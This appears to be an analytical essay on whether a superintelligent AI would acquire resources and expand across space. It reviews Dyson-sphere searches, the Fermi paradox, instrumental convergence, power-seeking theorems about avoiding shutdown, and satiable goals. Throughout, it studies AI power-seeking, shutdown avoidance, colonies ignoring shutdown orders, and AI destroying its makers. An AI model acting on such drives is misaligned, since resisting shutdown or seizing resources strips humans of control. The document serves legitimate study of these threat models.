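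A superintelligence might avoid the problem by sending exact copies of itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. A regime run by AI could preserve itself more completely by saving a perfectly loyal model and regularly replacing its workers with fresh copies of it.

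Random damage to the goal would be fairly easy to repair. Suppose the goal takes up a trillion bits and each stored bit has a 1 in 10 billion chance of flipping in a century. Once a century, the machine compares several copies of the goal and restores each bit to the majority value. With three copies, about three bits would end up wrong over ten billion years. With five, the chance of even one wrong bit would be about 1 in a billion. These figures assume that errors in different copies are independent. Majority voting would not protect against a design flaw that all the copies share or an enemy who alters them all.

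Exact copies can still conflict if their goal refers to whoever holds it. If an agent wants to control as much computing power as possible, its copy at another star wants that power for itself, so the two are rivals from the start. To avoid this, the agent would have to rewrite the goal so that both cared about the same outcome, such as the total amount of computing anyone does.

Copies with the same goal can also disagree about how to apply it. An agent that wants to protect human minds might send out two colonies that meet different kinds of altered or simulated people and reach different conclusions about which of them count as human minds. Restoring each colony from the original copy would erase what it had learned, but would also leave it less able to deal with new conditions or a rival that kept learning. The agent at home might also revise its own goals, and the colonies that had kept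 the original ones would then be working against it.

Even rare failures would matter in a galaxy full of colonies. If each of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars had a colony, and one colony in a billion began to replicate without restraint, there would be a hundred such rebels. Where loyal copies already occupied the surrounding region, a rebel might keep its own star but would struggle to take others. At an open frontier, it could outrun the loyal colonies. An agent that fears disobedience therefore has reason either to stay home or to fill its territory completely. Its riskiest choice is to scatter a few colonies that can grow without neighbours to contain them. It has less to fear from colonies so far away that nothing they send could ever reach home.

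### Expanding quietly

The backups that Ivliev recommends would be small probes carrying archives, instruments and limited equipment for repair and construction. By launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, a civilization could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If each probe that arrived made two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

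The proposal is partly a response to Popov's view that rational AI would lose interest in expansion driven by prestige and romance. According to Ivliev, Popov expects civilizations to become too complex for people to manage and to leave more of their strategic decisions to AI. But an AI that didn't care about prestige or romance could still want distant stars for their energy.

Ivliev expresses the case for backups as

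pV > c,

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups. Because c is so small, almost any risk of disaster seems enough to justify them.

The inequality leaves out the danger that a backup becomes a rival. If q is the chance that a backup would work when needed, and r is the chance that the programme creates a rival that does damage D, the condition becomes

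qpV > c + rD.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of disaster, the backups would work half the time, and a hostile rival would be as bad as the disaster. If the probes cost almost nothing, sending them is worthwhile only if the chance of creating such a rival is below 0.5%. The decision then depends on how well the agent can control its copies and hardly at all on launch costs.

Ivliev expects a careful AI to limit replication, check its outposts and keep the ability to shut them down. But a shutdown order would take 10,000 years to reach an outpost 10,000 light years away, and a machine whose goals had changed might ignore it. An archive with no factory would be safer, but it couldn't repair itself indefinitely and would be useful only if someone found it.

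The claim that one exception is enough also counts against Ivliev's expectation that successful expanders would stay quiet. If one civilization in a thousand wanted all the starlight it could get, it would take the stars the quiet ones had left unused. Quiet expanders could prevent this with outposts whose factories started building as soon as they detected a rival approaching. At 1% of light speed, a rival's probe would need 1,000 years to cross 10 light years, while Armstrong and Sandberg's machines could dismantle a planet in decades. An agent that had used almost nothing beyond its own solar system could therefore be ready to claim much of the galaxy.

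## What does the empty sky tell us?

If a civilization had surrounded the stars of its galaxy with collectors, astronomers could in principle detect the waste heat. They have searched for it around nearby stars and in other galaxies and found no convincing case. How much we can infer from this depends on what the searches could have detected and on how many civilizations ever existed.

### Seven warm stars

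A swarm of collectors dims its star and gives off the absorbed energy as infrared radiation. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) looked for this combination among about five million stars within 980 light years. They used visible brightness from the Gaia satellite and infrared brightness from the 2MASS survey and the WISE space telescope. They compared these measurements with 220,745 models of ordinary stars surrounded by swarms that had a temperature of 100 to 700 kelvin and captured at least a tenth of the star's light.

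WISE had detected about 320,000 of the stars at both of its longest wavelengths, and 11,243 of these resembled one of the models. The team removed stars in dust clouds, young stars (which often have warm dust around them) and weak detections, which left 368. They then inspected the images and rejected 328 stars that overlapped with other objects and 33 whose images were irregular or cloudy. The remaining seven, labelled A to G, were all red dwarfs, which are much smaller and cooler than the Sun. Their extra heat would fit swarms covering 3% to 16% of the star.

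Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, calculated the stars' masses and sizes and found nothing unusual for red dwarfs, so the heat probably comes from something else. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, billions of light years behind it. These galaxies produce most of the infrared light. WISE could not separate them from the stars because its images blur together anything closer than 6 to 12 arcseconds.

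Galaxies probably explain most of the other candidates too. Radio observations had already shown that the heat near G comes from a galaxy with an active black hole. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) reports strong evidence of background objects near B and C and suggestive evidence near A. That leaves only F without a known contaminant. However, the same check found nothing obvious near D or E, which do have known contaminants, so finding nothing near F is only weak evidence that F is unusual.

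Suazo and colleagues had thought such coincidences too rare to explain most of the candidates. They estimated that a given star has about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of having a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and applied this only to stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives just a few cases. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. This is an overestimate, since some of the galaxies would be visible in ordinary light, but it shows that the original estimate was unreliable.

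### Searching whole galaxies

Searches of other galaxies cover far more stars, but they can detect only civilizations that use a noticeable share of a galaxy's light. Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies in 2015 and could rule out only swarms that captured more than 50% to 80% of the starlight. In 2016, Lacki searched about three million galaxies for any enclosed so completely that they would glow only slightly warmer than the 2.7-kelvin sky, and found none.

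Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set upper limits on the waste heat from 19,617 galaxies by treating all the mid-infrared light from each galaxy as possible waste heat. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn starlight equal to 21% or more of the output of a galaxy like the Milky Way into heat at 300 kelvin.

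This figure is too strong. It comes from a standard rule that if none of N galaxies has some feature, the share that has it is probably below 3/N. But Huang and colleagues count only galaxies too faint to be giving off that much heat, so none of them could be a host. Their figures imply that they left out nearly 1,000 brighter galaxies, about 5% of the sample, and any host would be among those. Dust probably explains the brightness of nearly all of them, but the method cannot confirm this.

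*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) studied only 129 galaxies but tried to explain where each one's light came from. It fitted brightness at 24 wavelengths with models of the stars, dust and central black hole, with and without a swarm. It also added artificial waste heat to the data to test the search's sensitivity. In elliptical galaxies, which have little dust, the search detected half of the artificial swarms that captured 4% to 5% of the starlight. In spirals like the Milky Way, a swarm had to capture about 20%.

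None of the real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. In tests with simulated swarms capturing 25% of the starlight, the method had detected the swarm in 112 of the 129 galaxies. If a share f of all galaxies had such swarms, the chance of finding none would be (1 − f)¹¹², which is below 5% once f exceeds 2.6%. For swarms capturing 5% of the light, the method detected only 19, so the same 5% threshold allows up to 14.6% of galaxies to have one.

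| Search | Sample | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Suazo and colleagues | 5 million stars | Swarms at 100 to 700 K capturing at least 10% of a star's light |
| Griffith and colleagues | 100,000 galaxies | Warm swarms capturing more than 50% to 80% of the starlight |
| Lacki | 3 million galaxies | Completely enclosed galaxies just above 2.7 K |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 galaxies | Upper limits only, with no way to tell waste heat from dust |
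| Curtis and colleagues | 129 galaxies | Warm swarms capturing about 5% of the light in ellipticals and 20% in spirals |

### What the searches would miss

The searches are best at finding warm swarms and could easily miss the larger, colder ones that get more computing out of each star. A 30-kelvin sphere glows most brightly at about 100 micrometres, but the longest wavelength WISE observed was 22 micrometres. Such spheres would fall into the gap that *Slysh haloes* identifies between the searches for warm swarms and Lacki's search.

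An agent could also use too little energy for us to notice. The reversible computer described earlier, which erases one bit per million operations, would need to capture only about a millionth of the Sun's light, 100,000 times less than the smallest share that Suazo and colleagues modeled. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) considers a civilization that draws energy from a star's rotation. Such a civilization would give off about 10¹⁸ watts of waste heat, some 50,000 times humanity's present energy use but only a hundred-millionth of what a full Dyson sphere would give off.

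A civilization might even occupy most of the stars in a galaxy without changing the galaxy's total light much, because most of that light comes from a few bright stars. Curtis and colleagues note that small stars are the more natural choice for a lasting energy supply because they are far more numerous and last much longer.

Ivliev imagines probes that weigh about ten kilograms each. He argues that if an old civilization had spread this way, we should expect to find some trace of it in or near the solar system, so finding none is evidence against quiet expansion too. But no one has searched thoroughly enough for this to be a good argument, since a ten-kilogram object among the asteroids could easily escape notice.

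### Expansion on the largest scale

An agent that could collect the energy of a whole galaxy could probably reach other galaxies too. Olson (2017) infers in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that astronomers are more likely to find a large region of altered galaxies than a single altered galaxy. In earlier work he calculated the average final volume of such civilizations, given how often they appear and when they start. He works out what happens when two of them meet in the 2017 paper.

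In the model, each civilization expands in every direction at a constant speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Suppose humanity is about to expand and sees another civilization just starting to expand at a distance D. That civilization kept growing while its light travelled to us, so its radius is now vD. If D is 3 billion light years and v is 0.9, its edge is already 2.7 billion light years closer to us than it looks.

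By his formula, if both sides expand at 90% of light speed, humanity gets only about 6% of the volume it could have taken alone. At half the speed of light, it gets about 35%. Faster probes therefore help a latecomer only up to a point, because its rival has them too. Two such civilizations, each 3 billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, would eventually block us in every direction if all three of us expanded at more than 76% of light speed.

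Olson relies on the argument that almost any superintelligence would seek resources unless its makers had carefully designed it not to. Even if most alien species wanted nothing, he writes, accidents with badly designed superintelligences are "potentially one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe". This claim assumes the premise about resources, so it is not independent evidence for it. If the premise is right, alien species' modest wants would not guarantee an empty sky, because a single careless project could produce a superintelligence that expands into space.

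### Are we early because others will fill the universe?

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson, 2021) uses a similar picture to explain why humanity seems to have appeared early. "Loud" civilizations expand, visibly change the space they control and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

The argument assumes that life has to pass several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilization. If there are n such steps, the chance of passing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some small stars will last for trillions of years, so nearly all civilizations should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that we appeared so early because loud civilizations will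 have filled the universe by then, leaving no empty planets where new ones could arise.

Their model has three parameters, and they fit each one to a single kind of evidence.

| Parameter | How they estimate it |
|---|---|
| The number of hard steps, n | From the timing of events in the Earth's history |
| How often loud civilizations appear | By treating today's date as typical of the dates when they appear |
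| How fast they expand | From our not seeing any of them |

They estimate n from the fact that, on a planet where all the steps succeed, the steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 parts of equal average length. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.5 billion years, with perhaps 0.4 billion before life appeared and around a billion still left. This suggests between 4 and 13 steps, and they use 6 as a middle value. The expansion speed has to be high, probably above half the speed of light, because we would see slower civilizations long before they arrived, and many would look larger than the Moon.

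With these values, loud civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, we can expect at least one other quiet civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 becomes loud.

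The model behind these predictions has three parameters fitted to three facts, so none of those facts can test it. We may not be early if planets around small stars are unsuitable for complex life and there were few hard steps. In 2025, Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps, arguing that humans may have appeared when they did because the Earth's environment, including its oxygen, had only recently become suitable. It is also debatable whether we should treat ourselves as a random sample of civilizations that will become loud, since we don't know whether humanity will.

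### Perhaps nobody else is there

The Drake equation estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins. People usually use a single best guess for each factor. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this hides how little we know.

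"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine unknown fractions, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Each fraction averages 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilizations on average, and an empty galaxy seems practically impossible. But if we draw each fraction at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty in about 21% of cases. A few draws produce huge numbers of civilizations and keep the average at 100, while in many others several fractions are small at once, which makes civilizations much less likely.

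The real uncertainty is much greater, because nobody knows how likely life is to begin on a suitable planet, and defensible estimates differ by dozens of powers of ten. Using ranges that reflect this, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that we are alone at 53% to 99.6% for the galaxy and 39% to 85% for the observable universe, depending on how they account for the failure to detect anyone.

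The exact percentages depend on how wide a range we allow for the origin of life, and evidence that life began independently on Mars would lower them considerably. Even without exact percentages, we can't confidently expect a crowded sky, because one or more of the steps may be extremely unlikely.

### A worked example

Suppose we consider two views equally likely: that 90% of superintelligences expand in a way we would notice, or that only 1% do. Let N be the number of superintelligences we would expect to have arisen close enough and early enough for us to see any expansion. If they behave independently, the chance of an empty sky is e^(−0.9N) if 90% expand noticeably and e^(−0.01N) if 1% do. We can then use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each view.

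| N | Chance of an empty sky if most expand | Chance if most stay home | Chance that most expand, after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.1% | 99.99% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 41% | 99% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.012% | 90% | 0.014% |

If civilizations are rare, looking at the sky makes almost no difference. If they are common, it nearly rules out the first view.

In practice we don't know N. If we think 0.01 and 10 are equally likely, the chance that most superintelligences expand falls from 50% to 34%. The chance that civilizations are common also falls, from 50% to 31%, because their rarity would also explain the empty sky. If we were already 90% sure that civilizations were rare, the chance that most superintelligences expand would fall only to 47%.

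The empty sky is limited evidence against expansion, because if civilizations are rare enough, the sky is almost certain to be empty whatever superintelligences do. If we think there is a 50% chance that civilizations are that rare, an empty sky can at most halve the odds that superintelligences expand.

The table also assumes that we would notice every expander. If we noticed only one in ten because of cold swarms and small probes, N = 10 would give the table's result for N = 1, leaving a 29% chance that most superintelligences expand.

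### Nobody is left to see the fastest expanders

If a fast expander had reached the solar system a hundred million years ago, humans would probably never have evolved. Anyone who wonders where the aliens are must therefore live somewhere expanders have not yet reached. The absence of aliens here is weak evidence by itself, and the useful evidence is that we see none approaching.

Fast expanders are hard to see coming because they arrive soon after their own light. Ignoring the expansion of space, one that started a billion light years away and expanded at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 10 million years.

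Suppose expanders travel at a fraction v of light speed. Of those that started at a given time, light has reached us from all those within a certain distance, and the ones within v times that distance have already arrived. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a share v³ of the expanders whose light has reached us have also arrived, and only the remaining 1 − v³ can be visible to anyone still here. The table repeats the example for N = 10, given that no expander has reached us.

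| Speed of expansion | Share visible but not yet here | Chance that most expand, after looking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 87.5% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 27% | 8% |
| 99% | 3% | 43% |

If expanders travel at 99% of light speed, an empty sky is weak evidence against them even when civilizations are common.

This calculation takes our existence for granted, and some philosophers think it should not. According to the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers in our situation exist. If most superintelligences expand, a place like the Earth would have had only about a 1 in 6,200 chance of escaping in the 99% case, so there would be far fewer observers like us. Taking this into account brings the answer back to 0.014%. For fast expanders, the strength of the evidence therefore depends on how we should reason from our own existence, an unsettled question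 that better telescopes would not resolve.

### From alien machines to one built here

Even if we became convinced that many superintelligences had existed and nearly all had stayed home, the implications for one built on Earth would depend on why they stayed. If physics made distant resources useless to them, as it might if every worthwhile computation were serial and urgent, those resources would be useless to ours too. If they stayed because their designers gave them modest goals, we could expect ours to stay only if its designers did the same. Smart's transcension hypothesis and the aestivation hypothesis would also have different implications, since under aestivation a civilization expands before it goes quiet.

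Ivliev cites Michael Garrett's suggestion that AI itself may explain the silence, because artificial superintelligence may end most civilizations before they settle more than one planet. But a machine that destroyed its makers could still expand, and would be just as visible as its makers would have been. The explanation therefore works only if most such machines also die out, stay near home or expand very quietly. If AI does explain the empty sky, that is a reason to be less confident that a hostile superintelligence would spread across the galaxy.

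Even if the galaxy were full of superintelligences that stayed home, we could learn little from the sky about how they had treated their home planets. A machine could use all the sunlight falling on a planet like the Earth, and the planet would still radiate about as much heat as before, so a search for Dyson spheres would detect no difference.

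## Which goals give a reason to acquire more resources?

Astronomical observations give us little evidence about what a superintelligence would do, so a forecast has to start from its goals. Some goals would clearly lead it to gather matter and energy without limit, and writers on AI risk often claim that nearly any goal would. For other goals, it depends on what the superintelligence would have to give up to gather more. A few very modest goals could also lead to unlimited gathering, for surprising reasons.

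### From almost any goal to almost every star

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2008 that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a fuller argument about resources, which we can break into five premises:

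1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. It means we can't assume that a very intelligent machine would be wise enough to be content with little.
2. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal, such as faster computers, new lives, backups or defences.
3. Distant resources become cheap. Once an agent can build one working self-replicating probe, a single launch could eventually bring in a large part of the universe, so even a small benefit would justify it.
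4. The agent is a singleton, with no rivals able to stop it.
5. An intelligent agent will notice all this and act on it.

Bostrom concludes that an "extremely wide range" of final goals would lead such an agent to send probes in every direction until the expansion of space put the rest of the universe out of reach. He makes exceptions for agents that lack probes that take few resources to build, and for agents that arrive after others have claimed the universe. He also says nobody yet understands how an agent should act if it is unsure whether other superintelligences exist.

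*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports his estimate that the matter and energy within reach could support at least about 10⁸⁵ operations, enough to simulate 10⁵⁸ human lives. The Sun's entire output over five billion years could power about 2 × 10⁶⁴ bit erasures at 300 kelvin. If every operation erases one bit, an agent that stayed in the solar system and used only sunlight could perform about one in 500 billion billion of those operations. Bostrom also thinks a patient, unified agent without opponents could eventually take much of the accessible universe even if it was no more intelligent than humans.

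### Useful to have, but worth getting?

The argument is weakest between the second premise and the fifth, because an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three increasingly strong claims that people often conflate: that power would help with most goals, that most intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

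The drawbacks of acquiring resources matter even to an agent without scruples. Gallow's example in *Instrumental Divergence* is becoming a billionaire, which would help most people achieve their aims. Few try, because it would take most of their time and they would probably fail. Bostrom answers that the drawbacks of acquiring distant resources will shrink almost to nothing. Gallow objects that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so we can't know that the drawbacks are small for an agent without knowing its desires.

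Armstrong and Sandberg's figures show that the energy needed to launch probes is tiny compared with what the probes could bring in. That is enough reason to launch them for an agent that only counts energy, but it may not be for one that cares about time. Gallow writes that if an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would just keep the person waiting.

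One narrow result holds for every goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider an agent that gains new options while all its old ones remain available, at no extra cost and with the same value as before. If Π₁ is the original set of plans, Π₂ the larger set that contains it, and V(π) the expected value of a plan π, then

max V(π) over Π₂ ≥ max V(π) over Π₁.

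An agent that is simply given a second star can ignore it, so the best result it can achieve either improves or stays the same. A badly trained agent might still use its new options poorly. Sienicki and Sienicki add that acquiring resources takes time, changes the agent's surroundings and can provoke a response. Whether a star is worth acquiring therefore depends on how much it would help the agent achieve its goal and what the agent must risk to get it.

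### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) state part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They represent the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each state gives a fixed reward whenever the agent visits it. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns the most reward. They ask what optimal policies have in common across different sets of rewards.

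Suppose an agent can shut down for good or settle permanently in room A or room B, and cares only about its average reward over an endless future. It will choose the option with the highest reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three options. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. If there were 999 rooms instead of two, shutdown would be optimal in only one case out of 1,000.

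Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. If the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another (the same pattern of possible moves, with different states), then the first action is optimal for at least as many reassignments of the rewards among states as the second. For agents that maximize average reward, they show most reassignments favour avoiding any single dead end, such as shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open.

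The theorems have several conditions:

- The number of states is finite and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent behaves optimally.
- The environment has the necessary symmetry.
- "Most" means most of the ways to reassign a given set of rewards, with each way counting equally.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthened the result for a small example, from at least half of the reassignments to at least three quarters. They also extended the theory to non-optimal agents. They note that the real world is not fully observable, and that trained agents don't necessarily come close to earning the highest possible reward.

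None of these theorems is about collecting matter or energy. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They define power as the average value of the best future an agent can reach, over a range of possible rewards, and by this measure extra options could soon add little. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1). Going from a thousand states to a million adds less than 0.001, so even a small loss of reward in acquiring the extra options could outweigh their benefit. The extra options would remain valuable if a few very rare states had enormous rewards.

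### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad objects that the theorems are about staying switched on, not taking over. An agent could keep its options open in order to help people or save whales. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reassignments favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If a real agent would instead see Dreamland's states as much the same, the number of states is also a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

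Thorstad's last objection is that reassigning an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but it isn't mere luck that he has the values he does. Turner and colleagues partly accept this, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

These are good objections to using the theorems as a forecast, but they leave Bostrom's argument mostly intact. If an agent wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, more matter will let it calculate more digits, no matter how many other goals it could have had instead.

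Gallow tests that argument more directly by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, with random desires about every complete way the world could go, including how Sia itself acts. In any single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, so there is a 50% chance that it would rather leave the asteroids alone.

A series of choices is different. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are 100 prizes and Sia's tastes are random, the first is its favourite only 1% of the time, so it will nearly always wait. Gallow finds that if Sia's desires are random, it will tend to favour options that give it more choices later, leave less to chance and preserve its present desires. But favouring more choices can lead Sia to risk its survival. If one option is safe but ends the game, and the other is a round of Russian roulette followed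 by another choice if Sia lives, Sia will tend to prefer roulette.

Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources. A reader replied online that most random goals would still favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow answered that he was "not at all confident" what random desires would favour in that case.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that Sia is as likely to care about how it gets something as about what it gets. A machine built to calculate pi would probably care a lot about the digits and little about how it got them, so resources would be more attractive to it than to Sia. Its designers might also have given it limits that Sia lacks. We therefore need to know which goals real systems will have, and Gallow also concludes that this calls for empirical research.

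Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does, plus a little more in every direction, an agent that maximizes expected utility will almost certainly prefer the more powerful position, whatever its goal, and will accept some small risk to reach it. Gaining energy or computing power may come close to expanding an agent's options in this way, although Tarsney says that treating them like this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

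Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. In those cases, no measure of power works for every goal. Tarsney proves this with two kinds of control, which the table illustrates for ten possible outcomes. An "easy to please" agent likes all but one outcome, while a "hard to please" agent likes only one.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule out one outcome and the rest are equally likely | Chance if it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others |
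|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please | 11% | 25% |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection from it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. We can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goal.

Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easiest to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and harder to predict when it is one of many agents in a world where seeking power is risky. A singleton facing an uninhabited universe is closer to the first case, so Tarsney's view supports Bostrom's argument in the setting Bostrom intended. How strongly an agent wants power matters too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying its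 rivals.

### An agent that has nearly enough

Some goals are satiable, meaning that their value approaches a ceiling as resources increase. As an example, take an agent with the utility function

U = 1 − exp(−R/0.1),

where R is the amount of resources it controls, measured in stars. With one star its utility is already 0.99995. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would raise this to almost exactly 1, a gain of less than 0.00005.

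Suppose that trying to take the galaxy carries a 1% risk that the agent loses everything and its utility falls to 0. Its expected utility from trying would be 0.99, which is less than it already has, so it doesn't try. An agent whose utility is R would try, because it would end up with 99 billion stars on average instead of one. It would try even if the chance of success were only slightly better than one in 100 billion.

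The satiable agent's caution depends on what it already has.

| Resources already under its control | Utility | Largest risk of ruin it would accept for a galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | over 99.999999% |
| 1% of a star | 0.095 | 90% |
| 10% of a star | 0.63 | 37% |
| Half a star | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| One star | 0.99995 | 0.0045% |

With only the Earth's sunlight, this agent is almost as willing to gamble as one that can never have enough. It becomes cautious only after taking much of the Sun's output. The scale in the formula is also arbitrary. If it were 1,000 instead of 0.1, the agent would need 10,000 stars to be as content as the first agent is with one.

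A small unsatiable part of the goal can also undo the effect. Suppose the agent's utility is the same formula plus a billionth of a point for each star. The extra term hardly matters at home, but for a galaxy it adds 100 points, a hundred times the most the satiable part can provide. The agent would then accept the 1% risk of ruin. Anything above about 10⁻¹³ points per star would be enough. Thorstad describes a related danger he calls rapid swamping, where an agent values something so much that a feasible amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He asks what reason we have to expect goals like that. This example doesn't provide one, but it shows that even a very small unsatiable part would be enough if the agent could reach a galaxy.

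If expansion had no risks or other downsides, even the purely satiable agent would expand for its gain of 0.00005. Satiation makes an agent unwilling to take risks for more resources, though it may still prefer to have them.

### When a satisfied agent expands anyway

So far the agent has been safe at home. Suppose instead that it has a 2% chance of losing its star's resources, perhaps through an accident or an attack. Backups around other stars would cut this to 0.5%, but setting them up creates a separate 0.5% risk of ruin, for example because a colony might turn on its founder. Staying home gives an expected utility of 0.98 × 0.99995, or about 0.980. Expanding gives 0.995 × 0.995, or about 0.990, so the satiable agent expands too. If setting up the backups carried a 2% risk of ruin instead, the expected utility of expanding would fall to about 0.975 and the agent would stay home.

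As an approximation, an agent that already has nearly enough resources should expand if doing so removes more risk than it adds. The extra energy barely affects the decision.

The agent might need very few stars. If each site has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.04% with two sites and 0.0008% with three. If each new colony has a 0.001% chance of becoming a dangerous enemy, a fourth site would add more risk than it removed, so an agent worried about accidents would stop at three. It might need far more stars if it feared a rival that could gather a galaxy's resources and return to take its star.

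Bostrom noticed that even a trivial task could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips can never be certain that it has made exactly 32 and that all of them meet the specification, so it could keep acquiring resources to check.

Suppose there is a one in a million chance that something is wrong, and each round of checking cuts the chance to a tenth. The third round then raises the probability of success by only nine parts in a billion, but if checking has no downside, that is still a reason to do it, and the same is true of every later round.

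Bostrom's example requires that the agent has nothing better to do and that acquiring resources has no relevant downside. If each round carried a one in a billion risk of damaging the paperclips, the agent would stop after three rounds. It would also have no reason to continue if its goal were only to be 99.9% sure of having 32 paperclips. But once it was that sure, it would be indifferent to further expansion rather than opposed to it, so its designers would need another way to ensure that it stopped.

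### Goals tied to a time or a place

Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to harvest the rest of the universe. It could use the extra resources to calculate better ways to run the planet, or to build stronger defences around it. Both would bring diminishing returns, but he also expects acquiring more resources to keep getting easier, so the process might never end.

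The case for acquiring more resources is weaker for planning than for defence. If an agent's goal concerns only one planet, no plan can achieve more than the best possible use of that planet, and a computer 1,000 light years away would take at least 2,000 years to answer a question. An agent with a local goal is therefore similar to the satiable agent. It might take a large share of the resources nearby, but how much further it expanded would depend mostly on the threats it expected.

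Even an impatient agent could have reason to expand to other stars. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a probe to a Sun-like star is worth launching if the star is within about 2,800 light years, and at 10% the limit is still about 260 light years. This calculation includes only the energy for the launch and ignores the time needed to build collectors at the star.

An agent that would never send a probe directly across the galaxy could still fill it, because its colonies could keep sending probes to stars a few light years further out. Bostrom points out that an agent that values the resources of the distant future very little today also cares very little about what it would spend to get them. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the resources spent on a launch 10,000 years from now and the resources gained from it are both discounted by the same factor of about 10⁴³, so the launch is as worthwhile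 as it would be today. The much wider gap to Andromeda would probably keep the agent from spreading there.

A deadline is a much stricter limit. An agent that cares only about the next 100 years can't travel more than 100 light years in that time, even by hopping from star to star.

Goals that require contact between an agent's parts limit where it can settle just as strictly. If every part of a mind has to exchange messages with every other part at least once a year, the mind can't be more than half a light year across, so it could get fuel and material from other stars but couldn't spread its computation to them.

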